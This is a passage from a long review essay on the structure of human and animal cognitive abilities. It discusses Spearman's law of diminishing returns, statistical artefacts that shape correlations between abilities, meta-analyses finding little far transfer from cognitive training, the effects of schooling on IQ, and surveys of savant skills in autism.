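| Numerical ability | 46.2% | 40.9% | 0.37 | 0.31 |

The correlations among high scorers are lower by between a sixth and a quarter, but they are still clearly positive.

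Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*, combined 408 studies from 106 articles published over a century. Both the average correlation and the tests' loadings on g fell as ability rose, and the size of this effect hardly changed over that period. The effect often goes undetected in individual studies. Facon (2004), in *Are correlations between cognitive abilities highest in low-IQ groups during childhood?*, divided children aged four to nine into two groups by their scores on each of the seven subtests of a French intelligence scale in turn. The correlations among the other six subtests showed no statistically significant difference between the groups.

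Del Giudice and Crespi saw the law as the nearest human counterpart to the biological trade-off between generalists and specialists. But it could also arise without such a trade-off. *How Specific Abilities Might Throw 'g' a Curve* compares g to fuel. A shortage holds back every ability, so all of a person's scores are low. When a person has plenty, their abilities can differ for other reasons, such as how much they have practised each one.

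### How tests can produce the pattern

Suppose that two tests each measure the same normally distributed ability, plus luck that varies as much as the ability does. Their scores correlate at 0.5. If people are divided at the average ability, the variance of ability within each half is only 36.3 per cent of that in the whole population, while the variance of luck is unchanged. The correlation in each half is therefore 0.363/1.363, or about 0.27. A low correlation among able people is not evidence that correlations weaken as ability rises unless the less able group covers a similar range.

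Skewed scores make the range of ability differ between the lower and upper halves of a sample. If the sample includes a long tail of very low scorers, ability might vary twice as much in the lower half as in the upper half. The correlation between tests would then be 0.42 in the lower half and 0.27 in the upper half, even though the tests measure the same ability in the same way in both.

Tests with too few hard questions have a similar effect. Suppose that an extra unit of ability raises the score by only half as much in the upper half as in the lower half, because able people already answer most questions correctly. The variance due to ability in the upper half then falls to a quarter, from 0.36 to 0.09. If the variance due to luck stays the same, the correlation among the more able people falls from 0.27 to 0.08. This is a ceiling effect. A test with too few easy questions would instead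 weaken the correlation among the less able people.

Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, corrected for skew by replacing each score with the value its rank would have on a bell curve. Their samples ranged from over 800 to over 4,000 British twins, who took two verbal and two non-verbal tests at each of ages seven, nine and ten. They split the children into ability groups by their scores on the test with the highest loading and analysed the other three tests. The first component captured more variance in the low-ability group at every age and in both sexes, but the difference was significant only at age seven, mainly among girls.

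The adjustment cannot fully correct for a test ceiling, because spreading out the top scores also magnifies the chance variation in them, and children who tied at the maximum remain tied. Even so, the weak result suggests that much of the pattern in other studies may come from the shape of the score distributions.

Illness, low motivation or trouble understanding the instructions can also affect a whole set of tests at once. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, showed in simulations that such disturbances alone can produce diminishing returns. The people most affected tend to end up in the low-scoring group, where the disturbances pull all their scores down together. In the example above, if disturbances added 0.3 to the tests' shared variance in the lower half and 0.1 in the upper half, the correlations would be 0.40 and 0.32. This difference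 is about as large as the one among the Irish children.

### What remains in newer data

Dividing people into two groups throws away information, so recent studies estimate how the influence of g changes along the whole range. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, did this for 17,979 American children, who took tests up to seven times between kindergarten and fifth grade. The tests covered mathematics, reading, science, repeating numbers backwards and sorting cards by a rule that changes. Each score depended on g and also on g squared:

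score = a × g + q × g² + other influences

The score then rises by a + 2qg points per unit of g. If q is negative, extra g adds fewer points for children who already have more of it, as the law predicts.

Of 34 estimates of q, the quadratic coefficient on g, 26 were negative, six did not differ significantly from zero and two were positive. Bardach and colleagues describe the negative ones as small, but they can matter. In fifth-grade mathematics, the linear coefficient a was 0.84 and q was −0.12. Taken at face value, this means the predicted score rose by 1.08 per unit of g for a child one standard deviation below average in g, and by 0.60 for a child one standard deviation above. In fifth-grade reading, q was almost exactly zero.

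A ceiling on scores would also produce a negative q. The card-sorting test, which had a fixed maximum score, was the only test with a negative q on all seven occasions. Bardach and colleagues note that its first version would have been too easy for most children from second grade, when a harder computer version replaced it. But q stayed negative after the change, at −0.14 to −0.16, so the easy first version was not the only cause. The two positive values, for reading and for repeating numbers backwards in the first round, may have arisen because those tests were too hard for many new pupils.

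The study also raises a difficulty for the fuel analogy. If specific abilities can only make a difference once a person has enough g, they should matter more for children with high g. Bardach and colleagues found the reverse in reading, science and card sorting every time they tested the children. In fifth-grade science, the effect of one unit of science-specific ability was about 0.56 for a child one standard deviation below average in g and 0.24 for a child one standard deviation above. Specific knowledge seemed to make up for low general ability, although a ceiling effect could have contributed to this result too.

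Children's abilities also became more distinct with age. In mathematics, the loading on the subject-specific factor rose from −0.03 at the start of kindergarten to 0.41 in fourth grade, while the loading on g fell only from 0.88 to 0.84. We would expect this if children put time into different subjects, but it does not show that time spent on one subject made them worse at another. However, Blum and Holling found that correlations between tests increase with age. *Developmental Differentiation and Binding of Mental Processes with g through the Life-Span*, which covers eight studies of people aged 4 to 85, reconciles such results by proposing that abilities bind to g and separate from it in cycles.

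If the law holds, rising scores might weaken the positive manifold across generations. Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, compared 1,392 Austrian residents who took the same intelligence test in about 2005, 2011 or 2018. Over the whole period, scores on all six subtests rose by 0.2 to 0.9 standard deviations. Their index of the manifold's strength fell from 0.908 to 0.901, then 0.892, but the change was not statistically significant.

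The evidence indicates that correlations among cognitive abilities are modestly weaker among more able people, though part of the difference comes from the tests. Nothing in it suggests that correlations among broad sets of tests become negative at the top of the ordinary range.

### Lopsided profiles at the top

Very able people are often much stronger in some abilities than in others. In a study published in 2007, Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow followed about 2,400 Americans for more than 25 years. All had scored in the top 1 per cent on the SAT, a college admissions test, by the age of 13. Their combined mathematical and verbal scores predicted how much they achieved, and the difference between the two scores helped predict the field. Participants who were relatively stronger in mathematics were more likely to obtain patents, for example, while those who were relatively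 stronger in verbal ability were more likely to publish novels.

Psychologists call the difference between a person's scores on two abilities "ability tilt". Andrzejewski and colleagues calculated it by standardising each person's numerical and verbal scores and subtracting the verbal score from the numerical one. If the two scores correlate at r, the variance of the tilt is 2(1 − r), so at r = 0.5 its standard deviation is 1. About a third of people then have a gap of more than one standard deviation between the two abilities, even with an ordinary positive manifold.

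Selection makes lopsidedness look much more like a trade-off, as it may have done among the well-known language models. Let M and V be a person's mathematical and verbal scores. The correlation between them in any group where the two have equal variances is

r = (Var(M + V) − Var(M − V)) / (Var(M + V) + Var(M − V))

If two abilities, each with a variance of 1, have a correlation of 0.5 in a population, their total has a variance of 3 and their difference has a variance of 1. Among the top 1 per cent by total score, the variance of the total falls to about 0.29, while the variance of the difference stays at 1. The correlation in this group is therefore (0.29 − 1)/(0.29 + 1), or −0.55.

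Selecting students by their total score does not change their abilities, and about 99 per cent of the selected group are more than one standard deviation above the population average on each ability. A programme that selected students this way would find that its best mathematicians had relatively weak verbal scores, even if learning mathematics did not interfere with learning words.

The psychologist Thomas Coyle has studied tilt in many samples and explains it by investment, with time and effort spent on one field reducing what is left for a competing one. That is plausible, and it would be a trade-off. But one kind of evidence for it, a negative correlation between mathematical tilt and verbal ability, is partly built in, because the verbal score is subtracted in calculating the tilt. The correlation between tilt and verbal ability is

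−√((1 − r) / 2)

which comes to −0.5 when the two abilities correlate at 0.5. Showing that investment causes the tilt would require following students who spend different amounts of time on each subject, and checking whether the ones who spend more on mathematics make slower progress in verbal skills than they otherwise would have.

### Verbal and spatial ability after g is removed

In a 2007 study, Wendy Johnson and Thomas Bouchard removed g from scores on 42 tests taken by a sample of twins and their relatives. One of the main dimensions in what remained had verbal tests at one end and mental rotation of shapes at the other. Relative to what their general ability would predict, people who were better with words tended to be worse at rotating shapes.

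Some of this is arithmetic, because removing the first component from K equally related tests leaves an average correlation of −1/(K − 1). That is only −0.02 for 42 tests, but the effect is larger when the tests fall into groups.

Suppose we have ten verbal and ten spatial tests, and that tests of the same kind correlate at 0.5 and tests of different kinds at 0.4. These figures could come from a general ability, a verbal ability and a spatial ability that are uncorrelated with one another. If we subtract each person's average from their scores, as before, two verbal tests correlate at +0.05 and a verbal test correlates with a spatial one at −0.14. The average across all pairs is −0.05, as the formula requires. The correlation between verbal and spatial tests is lower than this average because tests of the same kind also share a verbal or spatial ability.

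The effect is most extreme for total scores. If V is a person's verbal average and S their spatial average, subtracting the mean of the two leaves (V − S)/2 for verbal and (S − V)/2 for spatial. These are the same number with opposite signs, so they correlate at −1 regardless of how V and S are related.

Verbal and spatial residuals can therefore be negatively correlated even if the two abilities don't compete at all. Researchers could avoid most of this problem by estimating g from other tests, such as reasoning and memory. The residuals would then correlate at about zero if verbal and spatial ability were independent apart from g, so a clearly negative correlation would be worth explaining.

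### Tests that barely join the positive manifold

The broadest recent search for tasks that do not correlate positively with others comes from Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological studies and online tools. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *If you are good at one intelligence task*, gave participants random selections from 62 tasks. Of the 1,891 pairs of tasks, 98 per cent correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.41. The 44 negative correlations averaged only 0.07 in size. Even the task most weakly related to the rest had an average correlation of 0.18 with them.

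Chance could easily account for most of the negative values. Participants completed six to eight tasks on average, and a person who takes seven contributes to just 21 of the 1,891 pairs. If 50 people took both tasks in a pair, a true correlation of 0.2 would come out negative about 8 per cent of the time.

Weak correlations can also come from unreliable tests. Reliability is the share of a test's variance that does not come from measurement error, and the correlation that researchers observe is

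observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

A test may seem nearly independent of the others only because it is short or noisy. If its reliability is 0.5 and the others' is 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.18 corresponds to a true correlation of 0.27.

Face recognition is a better candidate for a separate ability, because people differ in it reliably. Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues reported in 2010 that scores on a face memory test were much more similar in identical twins than in fraternal twins, but correlated at less than 0.3 with memory for words and for abstract art. The genetic results from UK Biobank suggest that simple reaction time also correlates only weakly with other abilities. Musical and perceptual tests vary in how strongly they correlate with other abilities. Spearman found that boys who were better at telling tones apart also did better at school, but his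 sample was tiny.

In Erceg and colleagues' data, no task correlated negatively with the others on average. Apparent exceptions may come from how tests are scored. Reaction times and error counts correlate negatively with other scores only because lower values mean better performance. However, researchers choose tests that they consider measures of intelligence, and Erceg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be intelligence tasks outside their 62 that do not correlate with most others. The results make it unlikely that a strong trade-off between two commonly tested abilities has gone unnoticed, but they are weaker evidence about skills such as finding one's way through a forest or recognising smells.

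### Other animals

Lefebvre found positive correlations across species, but correlations among individual animals of the same species are often much weaker. Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations between cognitive measures in a 2020 meta-analysis and found an average of about 0.19, less than half the human figure.

In one of the larger studies, *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits*, Langley, Adams and colleagues (2020) tested more than 450 pheasant chicks over four years. The chicks had to reach round a transparent barrier for food, learn which colour marked a reward, learn which of two positions held one, and remember which of ten wells hid a mealworm. The six correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from −0.17 to +0.24 and averaged 0.03. The first component accounted for 35 per cent of the variance, compared with the 25 per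 cent expected if the four tests were unrelated.

Unreliable scores could explain part of this. Lasting differences between birds accounted for only 28 per cent of the variance in learning colours and 17 per cent in remembering the well, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as sex and rearing group. With reliabilities that low, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.11. But Langley and colleagues used a model that separates lasting differences from fluctuations between sessions, and they still estimated the correlation between the two tasks at −0.16, with a standard error of 0.15. A correlation near the human average is therefore very unlikely for this pair.

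The genetic correlations, by contrast, were mostly estimated to be strongly positive, and a single component captured 69 per cent of the genetic variance. However, none of the correlations was statistically significant, and two reached the mathematical limit of 1, which usually means that there are too few data to estimate the value precisely. Langley and colleagues cautiously suggest that the birds' surroundings affect each ability differently and hide a common genetic basis.

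The chicks grew up without parents in identical housing, so they may have differed less in nutrition and experience than human children do. Under the budget model, smaller differences in overall resources would lower the correlations between abilities, which could also explain why the correlations were weak.

Wild birds can show a stronger pattern. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* (Soravia, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports on tests of 38 southern pied babblers in the Kalahari. The birds learned which of two coloured lids covered a mealworm, then learned the opposite rule. They also had to walk round a transparent barrier instead of pecking at it. One component accounted for 59.5 per cent of the variance in scores, compared with 33 per cent for three completely uncorrelated tests. But the only significant correlation, 0.65, was between the two lid tasks, which used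 the same wooden block and the same kind of choice. The barrier task correlated with them at 0.14 and 0.29. With 38 birds, a correlation of 0.29 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.56.

The choice of tasks matters in other species too. Langley and colleagues note that in their earlier work on pheasants, whether a single factor emerged depended heavily on which six of nine tasks they analysed. They also cite studies that found evidence of general intelligence in New Zealand robins and Australian magpies, and one of song sparrows in which visual learning did not correlate positively with the ability to hold back a response.

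Soravia and colleagues did find a possible trade-off, but between cognitive ability and reproduction rather than between two cognitive abilities. Among 19 dominant babblers, those with better general cognitive performance raised fewer fledglings per year. This negative correlation is notable because differences in condition between individuals usually hide such trade-offs. But age could account for some of the relationship, since older females performed worse on the tests and tended to have produced more fledglings per year, and the researchers did not fit a model of breeding success that included both age and cognitive performance.

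## Whether training one ability raises the others

Training experiments can test whether improving one ability improves the others, which correlations cannot. Psychologists use the term "transfer" for improvement on tasks that participants did not practise. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, define near transfer as improvement in a closely related area, as when studying algebra helps with geometry, and far transfer as improvement in a loosely related one, as when studying algebra helps with Chinese. If raising one ability raises the rest, training should produce far transfer.

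Many of these experiments have trained working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. People with better working memory tend to reason better. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* explains that if the link is causal, increasing a person's working memory should also raise their intelligence.

People usually do better the second time they take a test, so a higher score after training is not enough to show transfer. In *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, researchers gave one group six weeks of online memory training, gave a second group exercises in processing speed and gave a third no training. All three groups improved by similar amounts on several intelligence tests. A passive control group, which gets no training between the tests, accounts for this practice effect. An active control group, which trains on something else,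 also accounts for the effort people make when they expect to improve.

### Training working memory

Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues argued for far transfer in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008). Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason and solve new problems without relying on acquired knowledge. Their participants practised dual n-back, a task in which they saw a series of positions on a screen while hearing a series of letters, and had to notice when either matched the one a set number of steps earlier. The number of steps rose as they improved. Four groups trained for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, about 25 minutes a day, and each had a passive control group.

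The trained groups did better than the controls on pattern-completion tests, and training accounted for 7 per cent of the variance in scores. The gain grew with the number of days of training. Jaeggi and colleagues concluded that people could raise their fluid intelligence without practising the tests. This was a large claim for at most eight hours of training, and because the controls were passive, the gain could also reflect extra effort by people who knew they had been trained.

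Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013), in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, repeated the experiment with both kinds of control group. Young adults completed 20 sessions of dual n-back, 20 sessions of a visual search task that also became harder as they improved, or no training. The researchers used several tests for each ability, because a gain on one reasoning test might be specific to that test. Both trained groups improved at what they practised, but the n-back group did not gain more than the others on the intelligence tests.

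Other researchers obtained similar results. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* compared 20 sessions of dual n-back with 20 sessions of following moving objects. Participants were still better at the practised tasks six months later, but had not improved on any other test, including other tests of working memory. In *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues found that participants who practised remembering items while doing something else improved on similar tasks with different materials (near transfer), but not on fluid intelligence.

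The longest of these experiments addresses the objection that training was too brief. In *Training Working Memory for Two Years*, paid participants practiced for 40 hours over two years. Their working memory improved substantially, but their fluid intelligence, estimated from several tests, rose by only 0.08 standard deviations more than the control group's. This result (p = 0.52) is compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations, so a large effect is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

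### Larger and older groups

Adrian Owen and colleagues published a much larger experiment in 2010, in which 11,430 people took part online for six weeks. One group practised reasoning and planning, a second practised a wider mix that included memory, attention and mathematics, and a control group looked up answers to obscure questions. The trained groups improved on every task they practised but showed no transfer to untrained tests, even closely related ones. Participants had to train for at least ten minutes three times a week, or about three hours in all, so a defender of training could reasonably say that few of them had practised enough.

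Observational data on longer use of such programs are no more encouraging. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training* (Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer, 2019) compared people who said they used brain-training programs with people who did not, in two internet samples totalling 60,222 people. The users had no advantage in working memory, reasoning or verbal ability. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because people worried about their memory may be more likely to take up brain training.

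The best-known trial in older adults is ACTIVE, which enrolled about 2,800 Americans aged 65 and over. *Chronic pain and subjective memory problems are dynamic risk factors* describes the design. Researchers assigned people at random to no training or to ten sessions of one of three kinds:

- Memory training taught strategies for remembering words and stories.
- Reasoning training gave practice in finding the pattern in a series.
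- Speed training gave practice in finding objects on a screen as the displays became more complex and appeared for less time.

Some participants who completed at least eight sessions also received follow-up sessions about one and three years later. Each kind of training improved the ability it targeted, and the gains lasted five years, according to a news report, *Can brain speed training delay dementia* (2026). By ten years the effect of memory training had disappeared. If training one ability had raised the others, each of the three groups should also have improved on the tests of the abilities the other two groups trained.

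Coe and colleagues (2026) followed 2,021 of the participants for up to 20 years through claims records from Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026) reports a 25 per cent lower rate of dementia diagnosis after speed training, and no such difference after the other two kinds of training. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence* (2026) reports that the benefit appeared in people who also had the follow-up sessions.

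The dementia result is uncertain. Only people who completed most of the first course could receive follow-up sessions. They were probably healthier than those who dropped out, whereas the untrained group included both kinds of people. Three kinds of training, with and without follow-up, also make six comparisons with the untrained group. If no training worked and the comparisons were independent, at least one would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level about a quarter of the time. Even if speed training delays dementia, it may do so by protecting the brain from disease, which would not mean that faster visual search makes a healthy person better at reasoning.

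### Pooling the trials

A 2016 meta-analysis by Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined 87 publications on working-memory training. Training reliably improved scores on other working-memory tests. But trained groups showed no convincing improvement over active control groups in non-verbal reasoning, verbal ability, reading comprehension or arithmetic. If improving working memory raised these abilities, studies with larger gains in working memory should have found larger gains in them too, but they did not.

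In 2019 Sala, Gobet and colleagues combined 14 meta-analyses, with 21,968 participants, on working memory, video games, music, chess and exergames (video games that involve exercise). Gobet and Sala give the results for far transfer in two forms. The first includes all the trials. The second includes only those with active control groups and corrects for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive results. Each result is the difference in gains between the trained and control groups, in standard deviations.

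| Training and participants | All trials, uncorrected | Active controls only, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, typically developing children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, children with learning disabilities | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Working memory, older adults | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Other video games, adults | 0.15 | 0.00 |
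| Video games, older adults | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Music, typically developing children | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess, typically developing children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Exergames, older adults | 0.15 | −0.02 |

The average far-transfer effect is 0.12 standard deviations, or just under two IQ points, before correction and zero after it. Near transfer remained when trained groups were compared with active controls. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, had already found that the apparent benefits of chess, music and working-memory training were smaller in higher-quality experiments.

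Gobet and Sala also conclude that no kind of training works better than another. In the uncorrected results, the averages for the ten kinds have a standard deviation of about 0.04. Chance alone should produce about 0.05, so it can account for the differences between kinds such as chess and video games.

The corrected figures are less reliable as exact numbers. If chance errors are as large as Gobet and Sala estimate, ten separate averages would almost never all fall within 0.03 of zero, even if the true effect were zero every time. The corrections for publication bias may have pulled the averages together. The corrected column also combines better control groups with the bias correction, so it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from each. The results are good evidence that far transfer is small, but they cannot distinguish zero from a gain of a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

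### Replies from defenders of training

In 2019 a group of 48 researchers led by Shawn Green argued that every kind of training differs from the others and should be expected to have its own effects. On this view, averaging the effects of chess and video game training reveals little about either. Gobet and Sala answer that this is a hypothesis to test, and that the lack of real variation between kinds of training counts against it. *Training Willpower* describes a less uniform literature. Of 16 meta-analyses of training in executive processes, such as holding a goal in mind, ten found near transfer and four found far transfer. Some of that far transfer was between one executive process and another, and these are much more alike than memory and arithmetic.

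Jaeggi argued that training helps only those who respond to it. Jaeggi and colleagues (2011) trained schoolchildren on a working-memory task designed like a video game. Only the children who improved considerably at the game did better on tests of fluid intelligence afterwards, and they gained more than a control group that practised general knowledge. It is reasonable to think that training must improve memory before it can improve anything else, but the children who improved were not a randomly chosen group. They may have been more motivated or learning faster in general, and either would raise their reasoning scores too. *Working memory training shows immediate and long-term effects on cognitive performance* reported no significant transfer when children were divided in the same way, although its training differed in length and appeal.

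Others say the exercises have been too narrow. Hardy, Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Enhancing Cognitive Abilities with Comprehensive Training*, compared a varied online program with crossword puzzles and reported larger gains from the program. Several of the researchers worked for Lumos Labs, which sells the program. A varied program is also a weaker test of transfer, because if someone practises memory, speed and reasoning and improves on all three, each gain may come from its own exercises.

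Defenders of speed training make the strongest claims. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels* lists benefits from ACTIVE and related studies, including 48 per cent fewer at-fault car collisions and less difficulty with everyday tasks over ten years. Gobet and Sala, writing before the 20-year dementia results, did not find the evidence from ACTIVE compelling. Quick visual search helps drivers, so safer driving may be fairly near transfer.

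*Extended Long‐Term Effects of Cognitive and Aerobic Training on Cognitive Function* reports a recent trial of training among patients with stress-related exhaustion. Four and a half years later, the patients who had trained were 0.77 standard deviations ahead of the control group on a practised task and 0.68 ahead on memory for events. They were only 0.15 ahead on reasoning, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.39 to 0.69. The trial is evidence that training can have durable effects on memory, but its estimate for reasoning is too imprecise to show whether training helped.

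### Schooling

A year at school lasts hundreds of hours, far longer than any of these programs, and it raises scores on intelligence tests. This effect is hard to isolate because children with higher scores also tend to stay at school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from studies that used three methods to isolate it, and converted the results to IQ points, with 15 points to a standard deviation.

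| How researchers isolated the effect of schooling | Participants | Gain per extra year | Corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared adults who had similar scores as children but stayed at school for different lengths of time | 51,645 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Used changes in the law that made some people stay longer | 456,963 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 107,204 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

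Norway is an example of the second method. In the 1960s the government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, but districts made the change at different times. Men took an intelligence test when they entered military service, and each extra year of schooling added about 3.7 points to their scores.

The first method is the weakest, because a childhood test measures ability with some error. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* raises this problem about studies of higher education. Suppose that schooling had no effect, that childhood ability correlated at 0.5 with years of schooling, and that a fifth of the variance in both the childhood and adult scores were error. If years of schooling had a standard deviation of 2.5, the analysis would still show a gain of about 0.7 points per year, over half of the 1.2 in the table. Studies that use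 changes in the law or cut-off dates don't depend on a childhood test, so they are better evidence that schooling raises scores.

The third method gives the largest gains, but it compares children who are still at school, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that checked whether these gains last. The gains from changes in the law did last. They were about 1.7 points per extra year of schooling for people tested at 18 and 2.4 for those tested at 71. Gains from special programmes for young children tend to fade by early adulthood. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that longer schooling may lead people into more demanding jobs, which maintain the gain.

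Schooling improved every broad kind of ability the studies tested. In the cut-off studies, the gain was 6.2 points on tests of material taught at school, such as reading and arithmetic, and 3.8 on other tests, such as reasoning and processing speed. This comes closer to a general improvement than anything in the training trials. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* notes that knowledge can give people better strategies for tests of memory and reasoning, and that school may also place heavier demands on those abilities than whatever children would otherwise be doing. But children at school practise reading, calculation and reasoning in the same years, so the broad gain may be a collection of separate gains, and it does not show that learning to read made anyone better at arithmetic.

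### Whether schooling raises the general factor

On the common-cause account, a gain in g should raise every test score in proportion to its loading. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, checked this in 1,091 Scots, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at age 11, in 1947. At about 70 they took ten tests of reasoning, memory and speed. The researchers allowed for the score at 11 and compared three models:

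- Education raises g, and the higher g raises every score.
- Education raises g and also raises some scores directly.
- Education raises some scores directly and has no effect on g.

The model in which education had no effect on g fitted significantly better than either of the others, even after a penalty for its additional links. It had direct links from education to seven of the ten tests. The other three tests, which all rely on working memory, required people to repeat digits backwards, put numbers and letters in order, or remember a sequence of positions.

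The study's correlation table shows the pattern without fitting a model. Recalling a story and repeating digits backwards correlate about equally with the other nine tests (0.35 and 0.36 on average), so they should have similar loadings on g. They also correlate about equally with the score at age 11. If schooling had raised g, it should have improved both by about the same amount. Yet once the score at 11 is held constant, years of schooling correlate at 0.16 with story recall and at only 0.04 with digits backwards.

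These results favour specific gains, though not decisively. By the usual measures, the three models fit almost equally well, scoring 0.961, 0.963 and 0.966 on one index where 1 is perfect. Participants took only one test at age 11, so the researchers could not measure the change in g directly. Nearly 60 years passed between the two rounds of testing, and Ritchie and colleagues accept that schooling may raise g temporarily. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not settle the question in their larger analysis either, because most of the studies looked at particular tests and did not estimate g.

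### What the results imply for each account

Failed transfer does not refute a common cause. If g is a property of the brain that eight hours of memory games leave unchanged, people should improve only at the games, and on the whole they do. But the research has not produced positive evidence for g either. Even schooling, the most promising candidate for raising g, does not seem to raise every score in proportion to its g loading. The results also make it less likely that working memory is the common cause, to the extent that the training increased working memory and did not just teach people how to do the tasks.

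Failed transfer is harder to explain with the sampling account. If practice improved all the elements behind one test equally, a gain of half a standard deviation on it should bring a gain of about 0.22 on any test that correlates with it at 0.45. This is nearly twice the uncorrected average for far transfer. Thomson's followers would have to say that practice improves only a few elements, such as habits specific to the task. That is possible, but it means most of the elements behind the correlations are hard to train.

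Process overlap theory predicts transfer from the tasks used in these experiments, because working-memory training relies heavily on executive processes. Its defenders can say that practice teaches a strategy for one task without improving those processes. The experiment in which dual n-back training did not improve even other tests of working memory supports that explanation. The two-year experiment is harder to explain, because working memory improved but fluid intelligence did not rise with it, as the theory predicts it should.

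Under mutualism, how much training one ability raises the others depends on how strongly abilities reinforce one another. If the reinforcement is as weak as in van der Maas and colleagues' simulation of 16 abilities, training that raised one ability by half a standard deviation would eventually raise each of the others by only 0.08 standard deviations. A trial would need more than 2,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gain that small. The uncorrected average for far transfer is larger than 0.08 and the corrected average is smaller, so whether the trials support weak reinforcement depends on how far one trusts the corrections. Strong reinforcement between a few abilities in adults is much less likely, since it should have produced gains that the pooled trials would have detected.

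Mutualism is also compatible with training that has no lasting effect. If practice raises a score but not the ability's own limit, the score drifts back, leaving little time for the gain to improve other abilities. The fading of memory gains in ACTIVE fits this. The n-back results fit less well, because people kept their skill at the practised task for six months while nothing else improved. Kievit and colleagues found stronger coupling in children than in young adults, so experiments on adults may be testing mutualism at an age when its effects are weaker.

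These trials are no stronger evidence against trade-offs between abilities than against mutual help. If a person had a fixed total to divide among 20 abilities, a gain of half a standard deviation in one would lower each of the others by less than 0.03 standard deviations, which no trial could detect. An active control group might hide a larger loss, because its members also put time and effort into practice. To find a trade-off, researchers would have to train one ability intensively and then test the abilities most likely to compete with it, as happened by accident with London's taxi drivers.

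## Whether exceptional narrow skills require general deficits

Defenders of trade-offs cite savants who have an outstanding narrow skill alongside a developmental condition or low general ability. Perhaps the skill trades off against general ability, as an extreme case of the conflict between specialists and generalists that Del Giudice and Crespi describe. If so, outstanding skills should become more common as general ability falls, and damage to general abilities should sometimes bring out a new skill.

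### What savants can do

Kim Peek (1951–2009), the American who inspired the film *Rain Man*, remembered the contents of thousands of books but needed his father's help with everyday tasks such as dressing. His overall IQ was reportedly 87, but some of his subtest scores were well above average and others were in the range of intellectual disability. Stephen Wiltshire, an autistic British artist, draws detailed cityscapes from memory. The psychiatrist Darold Treffert (2013) reports in *Savant Syndrome* that the blind American pianist Leslie Lemke played Tchaikovsky's first piano concerto at 14 after hearing it once as the theme of a television film.

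In calendar calculation, a savant names the weekday of a date such as 8 October 2015. Regularities in the calendar make this easier than it looks. Dates seven days apart fall on the same weekday, so 8 October matches 1 October. In a year without a leap day, each date in October falls on the same weekday as that date in January. Someone who knows that 1 January 2015 was a Thursday can work out that 8 October was also a Thursday. A date falls one weekday later the next year because 365 days are 52 weeks and one day. If a leap day comes between, it falls two weekdays later.

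### How common the skills are

Savant skills are much more common among autistic people than in any other group studied. Treffert puts the rate at about one in ten among autistic people and one in 1,400 among people with intellectual disability or other brain disorders. The figure for autism depends heavily on what counts as a savant skill. Howlin, Goode and colleagues (2009), in *Savant skills in autism*, used both parents' reports and intelligence tests. Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014), in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*, asked parents about past and present skills. They also list earlier surveys, including one by Bernard Rimland and one by Sven Bölte and Fritz Poustka.

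| Survey | Autistic people | What counted | Share with a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rimland | 540 | Any special ability that parents reported by post | 9.8% |
| Bölte and Poustka | 254 | A current skill above the person's general level and above that expected for their age | 13% |
| Howlin and colleagues | 137 | A current skill of this kind, or an outstanding score on part of an intelligence test | 28.5% |
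| Meilleur and colleagues | 254 | A current or past skill above the person's general level and above that expected for their age | 62.6% |

Most of these figures come from parents' reports. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences* warns that such reports can misclassify children without an exceptional talent as savants, although studies that also tested some of the reported skills found the reports generally accurate.

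Meilleur and colleagues found that autistic people with a special skill had an average IQ of about 90, compared with about 80 for those without one. This is the opposite of what a trade-off between special skills and general ability would predict. At a given age and sex, each additional standard deviation of IQ multiplied the odds of having a skill by about 1.5. In Howlin and colleagues' study, nobody whose parents reported an outstanding skill had a non-verbal IQ below 50. Treffert writes that most savants have IQs between 50 and 70, though some reach 125 or higher. These figures are weaker evidence for a trade-off than they seem, because they don't compare savants with similar people who have no special skill.

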